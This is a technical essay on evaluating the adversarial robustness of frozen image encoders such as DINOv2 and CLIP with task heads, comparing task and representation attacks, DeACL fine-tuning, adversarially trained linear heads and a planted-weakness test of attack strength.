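Certificates are hard to obtain for large encoders, but anyone who has both the encoder and the head can attack the same model twice, once to increase the task loss and once to shift the encoder's features. The attacks differ only in their objective and use the same images, perturbation budget and number of steps. The head then classifies both sets of altered images, which gives two accuracies to compare with the accuracy on the unaltered images.

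The task attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as the representation attack, because it can use any altered image that the representation attack can produce within the budget. This is guaranteed only for a perfect task attack. Real attacks can miss altered images that fool the model, so the true robust accuracy is at most the lower of the two measured accuracies.

### Four possible outcomes

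Say that an attack succeeds if it greatly lowers the head's accuracy.

| Task attack | Representation attack | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | An attacker can move the features far enough to change labels without using the head | Whether another head would hold |
| fails | fails | This head on this encoder is robust at this budget, if both attacks were strong | Whether other heads are robust |
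| succeeds | fails | Harmful shifts exist that a search for the largest shift misses | Whether the encoder or the head is at fault |
| fails | succeeds | The task attack was too weak | How low the true robust accuracy is |

In the better encoder of the two-feature example, a cat has the features (1, 0.5), and an attacker can shift the first by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 1. The representation attack moves both features by the full amount, because that gives the longest shift. Each feature can go up or down, so four shifts are equally long, and the attack's random start determines which one it uses. Two of them change the label under the head (0, 1), which uses only the second feature. Accuracy is therefore 50% under the representation attack and 0% under the task attack. The failure is in the head even though both attacks succeed, because neither can fool the head (1, 0) on the same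 encoder.

When the task attack starts from the clean pictures, it stalls on the head (0, 1000), as described earlier, and leaves 100% of them correctly labelled. The representation attack still leaves only 50% correctly labelled, because its gradient never passes through the head. Running a representation attack is an easy way to detect masking by the head. Masking by the encoder hampers both attacks, so it can easily go unnoticed when their results are compared.

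### Standard encoders fall to both

Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the paired test on DINOv2 and its predecessor, DINO. They also tried two other label-free encoders, SimCLR and SimSiam, but their features were not good enough for segmentation or depth estimation. They trained a linear head for each task and ran both attacks with the settings described earlier (20 steps at 8/255).

For classification, the task attack was PGD with the cross-entropy loss. For segmentation, it was SegPGD, which weights the loss by $1-\lambda$ on pixels that the model still labels correctly and by $\lambda$ on the others. The value of $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises with each step, so the early steps concentrate on pixels that are still labeled correctly. For depth estimation, the attack was PGD with a loss based on the error in each pixel's predicted depth.

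None of the three standard encoders withstood either attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, the task attack reduced all their accuracies to 0%. The representation attack reduced accuracy to between 0% and 6%, except for DINOv2 ViT-B/14 on STL10, which kept 20%. In segmentation, the overlap between the predicted and true regions never exceeded 6% under either attack.

Accuracy can't fall below zero, so these results may hide a difference between the attacks. Depth error has no upper limit, and it does show a difference. For DINOv2 ViT-B/14, the error rose from 0.46 to 1.29 under the representation attack and to 2.74 under the task attack. Across the three encoders, the task attack added 1.8 to 2.7 times as much error as the representation attack.

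### An encoder that resists only one of them

The picture changed when Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned DINO ViT-B/16 with DeACL, a defence from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*. DeACL freezes an ordinary encoder $g$ as a teacher and trains a second encoder $g_R$ to minimise

$$d\big(g_R(x),\, g(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(g_R(x+\delta),\, g_R(x)\big),$$

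where $d$ is a distance based on cosine similarity and $\gamma$ is 2. The first term keeps the new encoder's clean features close to the teacher's, so that they remain useful. The second pulls the features of an altered image towards those of the clean one. Neither term uses labels. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the altered image comes from five steps of PGD that push the new encoder's features away from the teacher's features for the clean image.

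The table gives each result before and after fine-tuning. Higher is better for classification (accuracy) and segmentation (overlap), and lower is better for depth.

| Task and dataset | Clean | Representation attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94% → 91% | 1% → 73% | 0% → 2% |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 76% → 72% | 0% → 55% | 0% → 3% |
| Classification, STL10 | 98% → 97% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 23% |
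| Segmentation, ADE20k | 27% → 24% | 1% → 14% | 1% → 1% |
| Segmentation, CityScapes | 45% → 36% | 6% → 31% | 6% → 3% |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 56% → 51% | 6% → 30% | 0% → 2% |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth v2 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Most of the gain in resistance to the representation attack came within about 10 of the 100 epochs. Resistance to the task attacks barely changed throughout, except on STL10.

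An evaluator who ran only the representation attack would call this a successful repair. Running both attacks reveals a remaining weakness, 73% against 2% on CIFAR-10, but doesn't show that DeACL fixed the encoder and left the weakness in the linear head. Kowalczuk and colleagues don't draw that conclusion either.

### Why 73% against 2% doesn't convict the head

The two-feature example can produce almost the same pair of accuracies in two opposite ways. With the head (1, 2) on the better encoder, a clean cat scores 2, and the four longest shifts change this to 4.2, 3.8, 0.2 or −0.2. One of the four gives a wrong label, so accuracy is 75% under the representation attack. The task attack always picks that shift, so accuracy falls to 0%.

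On the worse encoder, the attacker can shift the first feature by up to 1.5. A clean cat scores 1.5 under the head (1, 1), and the four longest shifts change this to 4, 2, 1 or −1. Accuracy is again 75% under the representation attack and 0% under the task attack.

| Encoder | Head | Representation attack | Task attack | Best head of this form, task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | (1, 2) | 75% | 0% | 100% |
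| Worse | (1, 1) | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The better encoder has a pure head failure and the worse one a pure representation failure, but the paired results are identical.

This can happen because a linear head ignores most directions in feature space, so the longest shift may do little harm. A much shorter shift along $W_y - W_j$ may be enough to change the label from $y$ to $j$. Suppose we scale the features to length 1 and DeACL raises the cosine similarity under attack to 0.95. The altered features are still 0.32 away from the clean ones, which is enough to cross a boundary at a distance of 0.1 if an attacker can choose the direction.

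DeACL also trained the encoder against nearly the same attack that it later resisted. Both attacks search for a large feature shift, and they differ mainly in the distance they use and the number of steps. The 73% may partly be a result of that training. Fine-tuning could even have left the largest shifts in place and only made them harder for gradient steps to find. An evaluator could check by comparing the feature shifts produced by the task attack and the representation attack. If the task attack's shift were larger, the representation attack would have missed a shift it was designed to find.

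The two papers also describe the training images differently. Zhang and colleagues craft them against the encoder they are training, whereas Kowalczuk and colleagues describe them as generated with the original pretrained encoder. If the experiments followed that description, the new encoder was trained only on images designed to fool a different network, which is an easier task.

### Did the wrong training images cause it?

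Kowalczuk and colleagues blame a mismatch between datasets. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for pretraining, the DeACL stage and testing. Their encoder, a small ResNet18, reached about 54% accuracy under a 20-step task attack, 45% under AutoAttack and 80% on clean images. The DINO encoder went through both pretraining and DeACL on ImageNet, but its heads were trained and tested on other datasets. STL10 supports this explanation, since its images come from ImageNet and it was the only classification dataset where accuracy under the task attack was well above zero.

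If this explanation is right, the main weakness is in the encoder, which learned to keep its features stable for one population of pictures but not for others. Zhang and colleagues' result also shows that a DeACL encoder can withstand a task attack.

I would not put too much weight on STL10, though, because 23% is still far below 54% and the two experiments differ in architecture and label-free pretraining as well as data. More importantly, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned at a budget of 4/255 and attacked at 8/255, while Zhang and colleagues used 8/255 for both. The smaller training budget can't by itself explain the gap between the two attacks, because both ran at 8/255, but it could easily explain why accuracy was so low under the stronger one. Repeating both attacks at 4/255 would help separate these explanations, and so would a test on ImageNet, which the comparison doesn't include.

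### The missing measurement

The accuracies don't show how the task attack moved the features. Write $v = g_R(x+\delta) - g_R(x)$ for the feature shift under the task attack. Its movement towards a rival class $j$ is

$$c_j = -\frac{(W_y - W_j)\cdot v}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

Class $j$ overtakes the correct class exactly when $c_j$ exceeds the distance from the clean features to the boundary between the two classes. The smallest such distance is the feature margin. If $v$ is short and $c_j$ is nearly as large as its length, the encoder was fairly stable and the attack moved the features almost directly towards the boundary. If $v$ is long, the encoder was not stable, regardless of what the representation attack found.

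| Encoder | Head | Length of shift | Movement towards rival | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | (1, 2) | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Worse | (1, 1) | 1.80 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| Better | (0, 1) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

These numbers differ between the two cases that the accuracies could not separate. With the head (1, 2), the attack overshoots the boundary by 10%, so a slightly different head might resist it. With the head (1, 1) on the worse encoder, it overshoots by 67%. The overshoot is only a clue, though, because it is largest, at 100%, for the head (0, 1) on the better encoder, and replacing that head repairs the model completely.

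### When the representation attack does as well as the task attack

Pulfer and colleagues compared the attacks on DINOv2 with equal distortion instead of an equal maximum budget. They held every attack to the root-mean-square limit described earlier. To compare the damage, they define the *relative efficiency* of an attack on a task as

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{attack}} - P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{task attack}} - P_{\text{clean}}},$$

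where $P$ is the model's score on that task. An attack with no effect gets 0%, and one that does as much harm as the task attack gets 100%. The table adds the task attacks, and a larger encoder, to the representation attacks described earlier. Relative efficiencies are in brackets.

| Attack | ViT-S classification | ViT-S segmentation | ViT-B classification | ViT-B segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
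| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Representation, class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) | 11.8 (88%) | 23.5 (80%) |
| Representation, patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) | 0.0 (100%) | 7.5 (102%) |
| Task, through the classification head | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) | 0.0 (100%) | 14.1 (93%) |
| Task, through the segmentation head | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) | 43.9 (55%) | 8.9 (100%) |

Attacking the patch tokens destroyed classification as thoroughly as attacking through the classification head did. In these undefended encoders, unlike in the DeACL encoder, an attack can move the features so far that the attacker hardly needs to know which direction matters for classification.

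Relative efficiency can exceed 100% because the formula compares two imperfect searches. A perfect task attack would do at least as much damage as a representation attack with the same allowance. On ViT-B, the representation attack lowered the segmentation score by 73.3 points and the task attack lowered it by 71.9. The score measures the overlap of regions, but the task attack needs useful gradients, so it raises a loss instead, and a higher loss doesn't always mean less overlap. PGD may also fail to find the most damaging image. The representation attack did more damage on Imagenette too, where it left DINOv2 with 0.2% accuracy, compared with 4.4% under the task attack. In both cases, the task attack results understate the damage an attacker could do.

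Small differences in this ratio mean little for the same reason. Pulfer and colleagues report the ViT-S segmentation score under the task attack as 9.2 in one comparison and 11.8 in another. Using the second figure would raise the patch-token attack's efficiency from 97% to 100% without any change to the attack.

### Damage that spreads to another head

Pulfer and colleagues also tested each task attack on the head it had not targeted. On ViT-S, the attack through the classification head cut the segmentation score from 81.4 to 19.8. That attack didn't use the segmentation head, so a peculiarity of the classification head can't explain the damage. The attack must have disturbed features that both heads use.

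Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task attacks spread less widely than representation attacks. This holds for the attack through the segmentation head, which left classification accuracy above 40% on both encoders, but is less convincing for the attack through the classification head. On ViT-B, that attack lowered the segmentation score to 14.1, while the representation attack on the class token lowered it only to 23.5. Optimising an attack against one head may therefore harm the shared features more than directly attacking the wrong part of the representation.

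Testing a second head in this way adds evidence to the paired design and takes almost no extra work once the images exist. But both heads here learned to recognise the same kinds of object from PASCAL VOC, so they probably depend on similar directions in feature space. Damage to a head for an unrelated task would be stronger evidence that the weakness is in the encoder.

### Two classes make the gap look larger

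In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent paired test on detectors of AI-generated images. They put a two-layer head on each of three frozen encoders (CLIP, Swin and DINOv2) and attacked at 8/255 for 14 steps. They count an attack as successful only if the detector labelled the image correctly before the attack. They also report the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random generated image a higher "fake" score than a random real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

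| Encoder | Clean AUC | AUC, representation attack | AUC, task attack | Success, representation attack | Success, task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 50% | 100% |
| Swin | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 51% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 28% | 62% |

CLIP and Swin are less robust to the representation attack than Musso and colleagues conclude when they read its lower success rates as substantial robustness. The attack left both detectors with an AUC near 0.5, which means they could barely tell real images from generated ones. The task attack went further and reversed their judgements, so that real images scored as more fake than generated ones. A two-class detector that guesses at random is still right half the time. A ten-class model guessing at random would be right only 10% of the time, so the same attack on its features would appear far more successful.

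The number of classes may also explain why the same attack did much better in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which introduced it for general image recognition. There it came close to the task attack, and on average it shifted the model's decisions more than the task attack did. A larger shift doesn't necessarily mean more wrong labels, but it is consistent with an attack that pushes features far away without aiming at a particular boundary.

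Musso and colleagues then trained their own linear layer for the same real-or-generated task and attacked that layer's output. The success rate rose from 50% to 83% for CLIP, from 51% to 84% for Swin and from 28% to 49% for DINOv2. The attack still didn't use the detector's head, but the substitute layer gave it most of the direction it had lacked. This suggests that heads trained separately for the same task depend on much the same directions. If so, training another head in the ordinary way may not remove the weakness.

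This matters for defences that consider only a limited attacker. Lei and colleagues aimed to protect classifiers against adversarial examples crafted on the released encoder by someone who doesn't have the classifier. That threat is realistic, but a defence that withstands it can still be fragile. The DeACL encoder kept 73% accuracy against an attack of that kind, but 2% once the attacker had the head. An attacker without the head can train a substitute.

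### When an attack fails, which part deserves the credit?

DINOv2 held up better than the other two encoders in the detector test, even against the task attack. Musso and colleagues attribute this to the stability of its features, but other results cast doubt on whether that stability is a general property of DINOv2. Kowalczuk and colleagues reduced its classification accuracy to 0% at the same budget. *Dithering Defense* reports that 50 steps of PGD at only 3/255 reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 0% on the undefended ViT-S/14. On the same encoder, the depth error rose from 0.55 to 6.41. The detector's better result may come from its head, its task, the size of the encoder or an attack that stalled after 14 steps.

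A stronger attack can reverse such comparisons, and changing only the classifier can alter the gap between encoders. In *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the largest DINOv2 encoder kept 12.12% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, and a MoCo encoder kept 5.98%. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the order reversed, with 3.28% for DINOv2 and 3.88% for MoCo. Removing a normalisation layer from the classifier then widened MoCo's lead, to 6.26% against 3.08%.

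## How can the head be tested while the encoder is held fixed?

Removing one normalisation layer from the classifier widened MoCo's lead over DINOv2. An evaluator can also measure the head's effect deliberately by freezing the encoder, training several heads on its features for the same task, and attacking each complete model on the same images with the same budget and settings. Any difference in true robust accuracy must then come from the heads.

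Each head needs its own attack. Images crafted against one head push the features towards that head's decision boundary, and they may fail against a second head only because its boundary is elsewhere. The second head would then look more robust than it is.

With hundreds of features, an evaluator can only train a few good candidates, so much depends on how the training works.

### Clean and adversarial training of a linear head

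Most of the evidence comes from adversarial contrastive learning, which is contrastive pretraining on attacked images. To judge the encoder, researchers freeze it and fit a linear head in one of two ways. *Standard linear fine-tuning* is linear probing on clean images:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(W g(x),\, y\big).$$

*Adversarial linear fine-tuning* trains on attacked images:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(W g(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

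(The names are misleading, since the encoder stays frozen in both.)

In adversarial training of the head, PGD first searches for the changes to each image that most raise the loss under the current head. A gradient step then lowers the loss on the altered images by changing $W$ alone. These two steps repeat for every batch. Fan, Liu and colleagues used 10 PGD steps at 8/255 and 25 passes through the data in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021). Adversarial training can't rely on stored feature vectors as clean training can, because the worst changes depend on $W$, so every PGD step has to run forwards and backwards through the encoder.

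If the attack always found the worst $\delta$, the outer minimization over $W$ would be convex. The cross-entropy is convex in $W$ for any fixed $\delta$, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so training couldn't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The only difficulty is the inner search for $\delta$, which is hard because the encoder isn't linear.

The two-feature example shows how the two kinds of training differ. On clean pictures, gradient descent from zero weights moves the head in the direction of the cat's own features, (1, 0.5). Under attack, any weight on the second feature lowers the worst-case score, so adversarial training arrives at (1, 0). At the original budget both heads are robust, with worst-case scores of 0.55 and 0.8. If the budget doubles, the attacker can shift the features by up to 0.4 and 2, and the worst-case scores become

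$$1.25 - 0.4 - 1 = -0.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.4 = 0.6.$$

The clean-trained head now has a robust accuracy of 0%, and the adversarially trained head has 100%. The head gap for the clean-trained head has risen from zero to 100 points, although neither that head nor the encoder has changed.

### How much does the second head gain?

The table compares the two heads on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using ResNet-18 encoders throughout. The PGD rows, with 20 attack steps, come from Fan and colleagues. The AutoAttack rows come from *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023).

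| Encoder | Attack | Robust accuracy, clean head | Robust accuracy, adversarial head | Difference | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | PGD | 44.40% | 46.75% | +2.35 | −0.71 |
| RoCL | PGD | 39.54% | 43.11% | +3.57 | −2.57 |
| ACL | PGD | 42.87% | 45.40% | +2.53 | −0.17 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | PGD | 50.45% | 52.01% | +1.56 | −1.46 |
| Supervised | AutoAttack | 46.23% | 47.00% | +0.77 | −1.13 |
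| RoCL | AutoAttack | 26.12% | 29.69% | +3.57 | −2.28 |
| ACL | AutoAttack | 37.62% | 40.91% | +3.29 | −2.75 |
| AdvCL, CIFAR-10 only | AutoAttack | 37.46% | 37.28% | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | AutoAttack | 42.57% | 42.54% | −0.03 | −1.44 |
| DynACL | AutoAttack | 45.04% | 45.72% | +0.68 | −4.54 |
| DynACL++ | AutoAttack | 46.46% | 47.95% | +1.49 | −0.97 |

The supervised encoder comes from ordinary adversarial training with labels. RoCL and ACL are early forms of adversarial contrastive learning. Fan and colleagues' own method, AdvCL, adds training on made-up labels, created by clustering another pretrained network's features. Luo and colleagues' DynACL starts with heavily cropped and recoloured pictures and makes these alterations milder during training. DynACL++ adds a short final stage with cluster labels.

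Changing the encoder affects robustness far more here than changing how the head is trained. With clean-trained heads, accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 26% to 46% across encoders, a spread of 20 points, while training the head adversarially adds at most 3.6 points. The encoders rank in the same order with either type of head.

The choice of head can still affect how large the difference between two encoders appears. ACL and the CIFAR-10 version of AdvCL are 0.2 points apart with clean heads and 3.6 points apart with adversarial heads. This matters because improvements in pretraining are often small. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, added a penalty to DynACL that makes the features depend less on a picture's style, and robust accuracy on STL10 rose from 46.49% to 47.66%. That 1.2-point gain is smaller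 than several of the differences between heads in the table, so such a comparison is fair only if both encoders have heads trained the same way.

The gain can be larger. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022), replacing a head trained on clean images with one trained adversarially raised a CIFAR-10 encoder's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.00% to 48.31%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 84.14% to 79.40%.

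Fan and colleagues take AdvCL's small difference as a sign that its features are robust enough for an ordinary head. Their figures support this only weakly, since AdvCL's 1.56 points is not far below the supervised encoder's 2.35. The AutoAttack results are more convincing, since AdvCL gains nothing while RoCL and ACL each gain more than 3 points. A plausible reason for AdvCL's result is that its pretraining already trains a linear head adversarially on the cluster labels. But DynACL++ also uses cluster labels, and it gains more from an adversarial head than plain DynACL does.

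A small head gap isn't by itself evidence of a good encoder either, since the worse encoder in the two-feature example has a gap of zero.

### Why the difference is a lower bound, and when it isn't

Write $h_0$ for the clean head and $h_1$ for the adversarial one. The head gap compares $h_0$ with the best allowed head, and $h_1$ is one of the allowed heads, so

$$\max_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} R(h') - R(h_0) \;\ge\; R(h_1) - R(h_0).$$

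Some other linear head may do better than $h_1$, because adversarial training minimises the average cross-entropy on training images, whereas $R$ counts correct labels on test images. A few images with very high losses can shift the boundaries so that the head gets fewer images right. The true gap can't be negative, because $h_0$ is itself an allowed head, so AdvCL's difference of −0.18 gives only a lower bound of zero. That difference is also too small to be meaningful, since each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point on a test set of 10,000 images.

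The inequality concerns true robust accuracy, but an attack measures something equal or higher. If $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the amounts by which the attack overstates the two heads' robust accuracy, then

$$\text{measured difference} = R(h_1) - R(h_0) + (e_1 - e_0).$$

When the attack misses more adversarial examples for the new head than for the old one, the measured difference is too large and may exceed the head gap.

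This seems to have happened with AdvCL. Both papers report the same figures for its ImageNet version with a clean head (42.57% under AutoAttack and 80.85% on clean images), so they presumably describe the same encoder and head. The adversarial head gained 1.56 points over the clean head under PGD and nothing under AutoAttack. Fan and colleagues trained the adversarial head against PGD, and part of what it learned may be specific to that attack. (Luo and colleagues may have trained their own adversarial head, but its clean accuracy differs by only 0.02 points.) PGD overstates the clean head's robust accuracy by almost 8 points, several times the difference between the heads.

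To get a strict lower bound, an evaluator would have to subtract the attacked accuracy of $h_0$ from the certified accuracy of $h_1$. Certificates for encoders of this size are so loose that the result would usually be negative. In practice, the best available estimate comes from running AutoAttack on both heads.

Results from only one head don't show how much more robust a better head on the same encoder would be. Zhang and colleagues evaluate their DeACL encoder mainly by attacking a single head trained on clean data, so a better linear head on the same features might exceed the 45% accuracy they report under AutoAttack.

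### How much robustness survives a clean head on a new task?

If a developer has a robust encoder but lacks the resources for adversarial training, a head trained only on clean examples may be the only option. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested this setup in two ways in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*.

Shafahi and colleagues took adversarially trained Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and divided each into 17 blocks. They reset the last block, retrained it on clean images, and measured accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Then they repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on. Retraining only the final layers raised robust accuracy slightly, but robust accuracy dropped suddenly as the retraining reached further back into the network. They conclude that the robustness lies mainly in the deep features.

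Carletti and colleagues questioned this because it rested on so few models, and the fresh clean head in their CIFAR-10 test lost about 14 points of robust accuracy. The budgets may explain much of the disagreement. A change of 8/255 to every colour value of a CIFAR image has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, so Carletti and colleagues' Euclidean budget of 3 allows every change that Shafahi and colleagues allowed and many more. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the loss was about 1 point. Similarly, the heads in the two-feature example do not differ at the original budget but differ greatly at double that budget. However, Carletti and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each budget, and the two papers used different architectures, so the budget may not be the only cause.

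Shafahi and colleagues then froze an adversarially trained encoder, fitted a linear head to clean images from a second dataset, and attacked the combined network with 20 steps of PGD. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a network adversarially trained on that second dataset.

| Encoder trained on | New task | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarially trained on the task |
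|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

The clean heads reached 39% to 51% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training. Clean heads on encoders that had only ordinary training reached at most 0.05% on the same tasks. The heads had the same form and training in both cases, so the difference comes from the encoders.

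The remaining shortfall is harder to attribute to the encoder or the head, because the networks in the last column have different encoders as well as different heads. Dividing it fairly between the two would require an adversarially trained head on the same frozen encoder.

Shafahi and colleagues describe the ImageNet encoder's result on CIFAR-10 more favourably, pointing out that its robust accuracy of 22.66% is most of the roughly 27% it achieved on ImageNet. But the two figures aren't comparable, because random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Robust accuracy was about 46% of clean accuracy on ImageNet and about 26% on CIFAR-10.

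They also split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes to see whether similar data helps. An encoder trained on one half had a robust accuracy of 25.16% with a new head for the same classes and 15.86% with a head for the other classes. The encoder had already learned to tell the first head's classes apart under attack. A poor result on new classes may therefore mean that the encoder never learned robust features for them, which retraining the head could not fix.

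With few CIFAR-100 training images per class, a clean head on a robust encoder had a better average of clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch or adversarial fine-tuning from the same ImageNet encoder. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy.

### Larger heads and other tasks

A linear head can only use flat boundaries, so a non-linear head might do better. Shafahi and colleagues added hidden layers of 2,048 units to CIFAR-100 heads built on ImageNet encoders. One hidden layer was enough to fit the clean training images perfectly, but accuracy on new clean images didn't improve.

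On the encoder with ordinary training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% with a linear head to 0.03%, 0.09%, 0.31% and 6.61% with heads of 1, 2, 3 and 5 hidden layers. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the larger heads were masking the gradients, so they repeated the attack with the CW loss, and accuracy fell to 0.00%. The extra layers had not made the classifier robust, but an evaluator who used only PGD could have credited them with a gain of nearly 7 points. On the robust encoder, the larger heads stayed robust under the same CW attack.

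In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) froze eight ResNet50 encoders, seven of them trained without labels, and fitted each with heads for ImageNet classification, segmentation and person detection. Under attack, scores fell by 46–57% for classification, 73–78% for segmentation and 75–85% for detection. The label-free encoders were generally more robust than the supervised one in classification, but much of this advantage disappeared in the other two tasks. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the task-specific parts may override the encoder's robustness.

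That is possible, but the larger drops don't show it, because the three tasks use different attacks and scores, and a detector has to find an object's position as well as name it. Comparisons within one task are more reliable because the head design and the attacks are the same for all encoders. The best encoder differs from task to task. DINO came sixth of eight in classification under attack and first in detection, while VICReg, another label-free encoder, came third in classification and seventh in detection. An encoder's rank with one kind of head therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank with another.

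### Attacking the head without the encoder

An evaluator can also leave the encoder out of the attack and change the features directly:

$$\max_{\|v\|_2 \le r} L\big(W(g(x) + v),\, y\big).$$

This needs only the head and one stored feature vector per image, so it is much faster than an attack on the pixels.

With a linear head, the most damaging feature change can be computed directly. It points straight at the nearest decision boundary, so the label changes once $r$ exceeds the feature margin. A non-linear head usually has no formula for this change, but PGD can search for it over $v$ instead of over the pixels.

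A direct attack can make a head look worse than it is, because the altered features may not match any allowed picture. This is why the head (1, 0) on the better two-feature encoder failed the earlier margin condition even though no real attack fools it. A direct attack with $r = 1.02$ moves the cat to (−0.02, 0.5), but a real attacker can lower the first feature only to 0.8.

Rescaling the features fixed the margin condition in this example, and a direct attack can use the same idea. If a matrix $\Sigma$ describes how far real attacks move the features in each direction, the evaluator can allow only changes with $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v \le 1$, which form an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The correct class's lead over a rival class $j$ can then fall by at most

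$$\sqrt{(W_y - W_j)^\top\, \Sigma\, (W_y - W_j)}.$$

In the example, an ellipse with half-widths 0.2 and 1 gives the right answer for the three original heads, but it can make other heads look more robust than they are. The head (1, 1.7) has a clean score of 1.85, which can fall by at most 1.71 within the ellipse, so its label appears safe. A real attacker can push both features to their limits at once, which lowers the score by 1.9 and changes the label. Direct attacks are useful for comparing many heads quickly, but a final measurement still needs an attack on the image.

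### Planting a weakness to test the attack

The larger heads on Shafahi and colleagues' fragile encoder looked robust only because the attack was too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test described earlier to detect this problem. It plants a weakness in a new head on the frozen encoder and checks whether the attack finds it. The procedure for each test picture $x$ is as follows.

1. Make 999 random copies of $x$ that stay at least 5% inside the budget. Label these and $x$ itself 0.
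2. Make one copy at a corner of the allowed range, where every colour value has moved by the full budget. Label it 1.
3. Pass all the copies through the frozen encoder and fit a linear head that separates the two labels perfectly. Skip the picture if no such head exists.
4. Rescale the weights so that the scores cover the same range as the original head's, and shift the boundary until it almost touches the features of the corner copy.
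5. Run the original attack on $x$ through the new head.

The earlier encoder $g(x) = x^2$ shows how a weak attack fails. Let the picture be 0.5 and the budget 0.1. Suppose the corner copy is at 0.6, where the feature is 0.36, and the nearest inner copy is at 0.59, where it is about 0.348. A head with its boundary at 0.355 separates them. An attack with steps of 0.04 reaches 0.6 in three steps and succeeds, but one with five steps of 0.01 stops at 0.55, where the feature is about 0.30, and fails. The weaker attack would also have made the original model look more robust than it is.

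Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes within the budget to check that the test is not too easy. The test is informative only if the real attack succeeds much more often than the random changes do. Moving the boundary towards the corner copy makes the random changes succeed less often.

They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and required a success rate of at least 95% to pass. Stronger attacks have broken all 13 defences, so a perfect test would have failed every evaluation.

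| Kind of model | Evaluation failed the test | Evaluation passed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | Buckman and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues; Mustafa and colleagues; Pang and colleagues (mixup inference); Sarkar and colleagues; Haichao Zhang and Xu | Sen and colleagues; Haichao Zhang and Wang |
| Other head | Verma and Swami; Pang and colleagues (class prototypes) | none |
| Classifier with a detector of attacks | Roth and colleagues; Shan and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | none |

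Nobody had broken the defences by Sarkar and by Yang before Zimmermann and colleagues' work. The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence found the planted weakness on only 4% of images. Its code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the model changed from step to step. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted weakness on every image and broke the defence.

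Yang and colleagues' defence rejects inputs that a separate detector flags, so an attack has to fool the classifier and evade the detector. To test attacks on such models, Zimmermann and colleagues plant an adversarial example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this test by luck, so they also run an inverted test, in which the attack must find a planted example that the detector rejects. The original attack succeeded on 26% of images in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector reached 99% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

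The two evaluations that passed had different problems. Sen and colleagues' attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label rather than from the correct one, which sometimes corrected images the model already got wrong. The test can't detect this flaw in the attack because the new head always labels the clean image correctly. For Haichao Zhang and Wang's defence, random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, even with ten times as many inner copies, so the test was too easy to be informative.

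Results on Mustafa and colleagues' defence show that the test can separate weak attacks from strong ones. The defence's robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under an improved PGD and 0.71% under FAB. When Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary closer to the corner copy, the two PGD attacks found the planted weakness less often, while FAB still found it every time.

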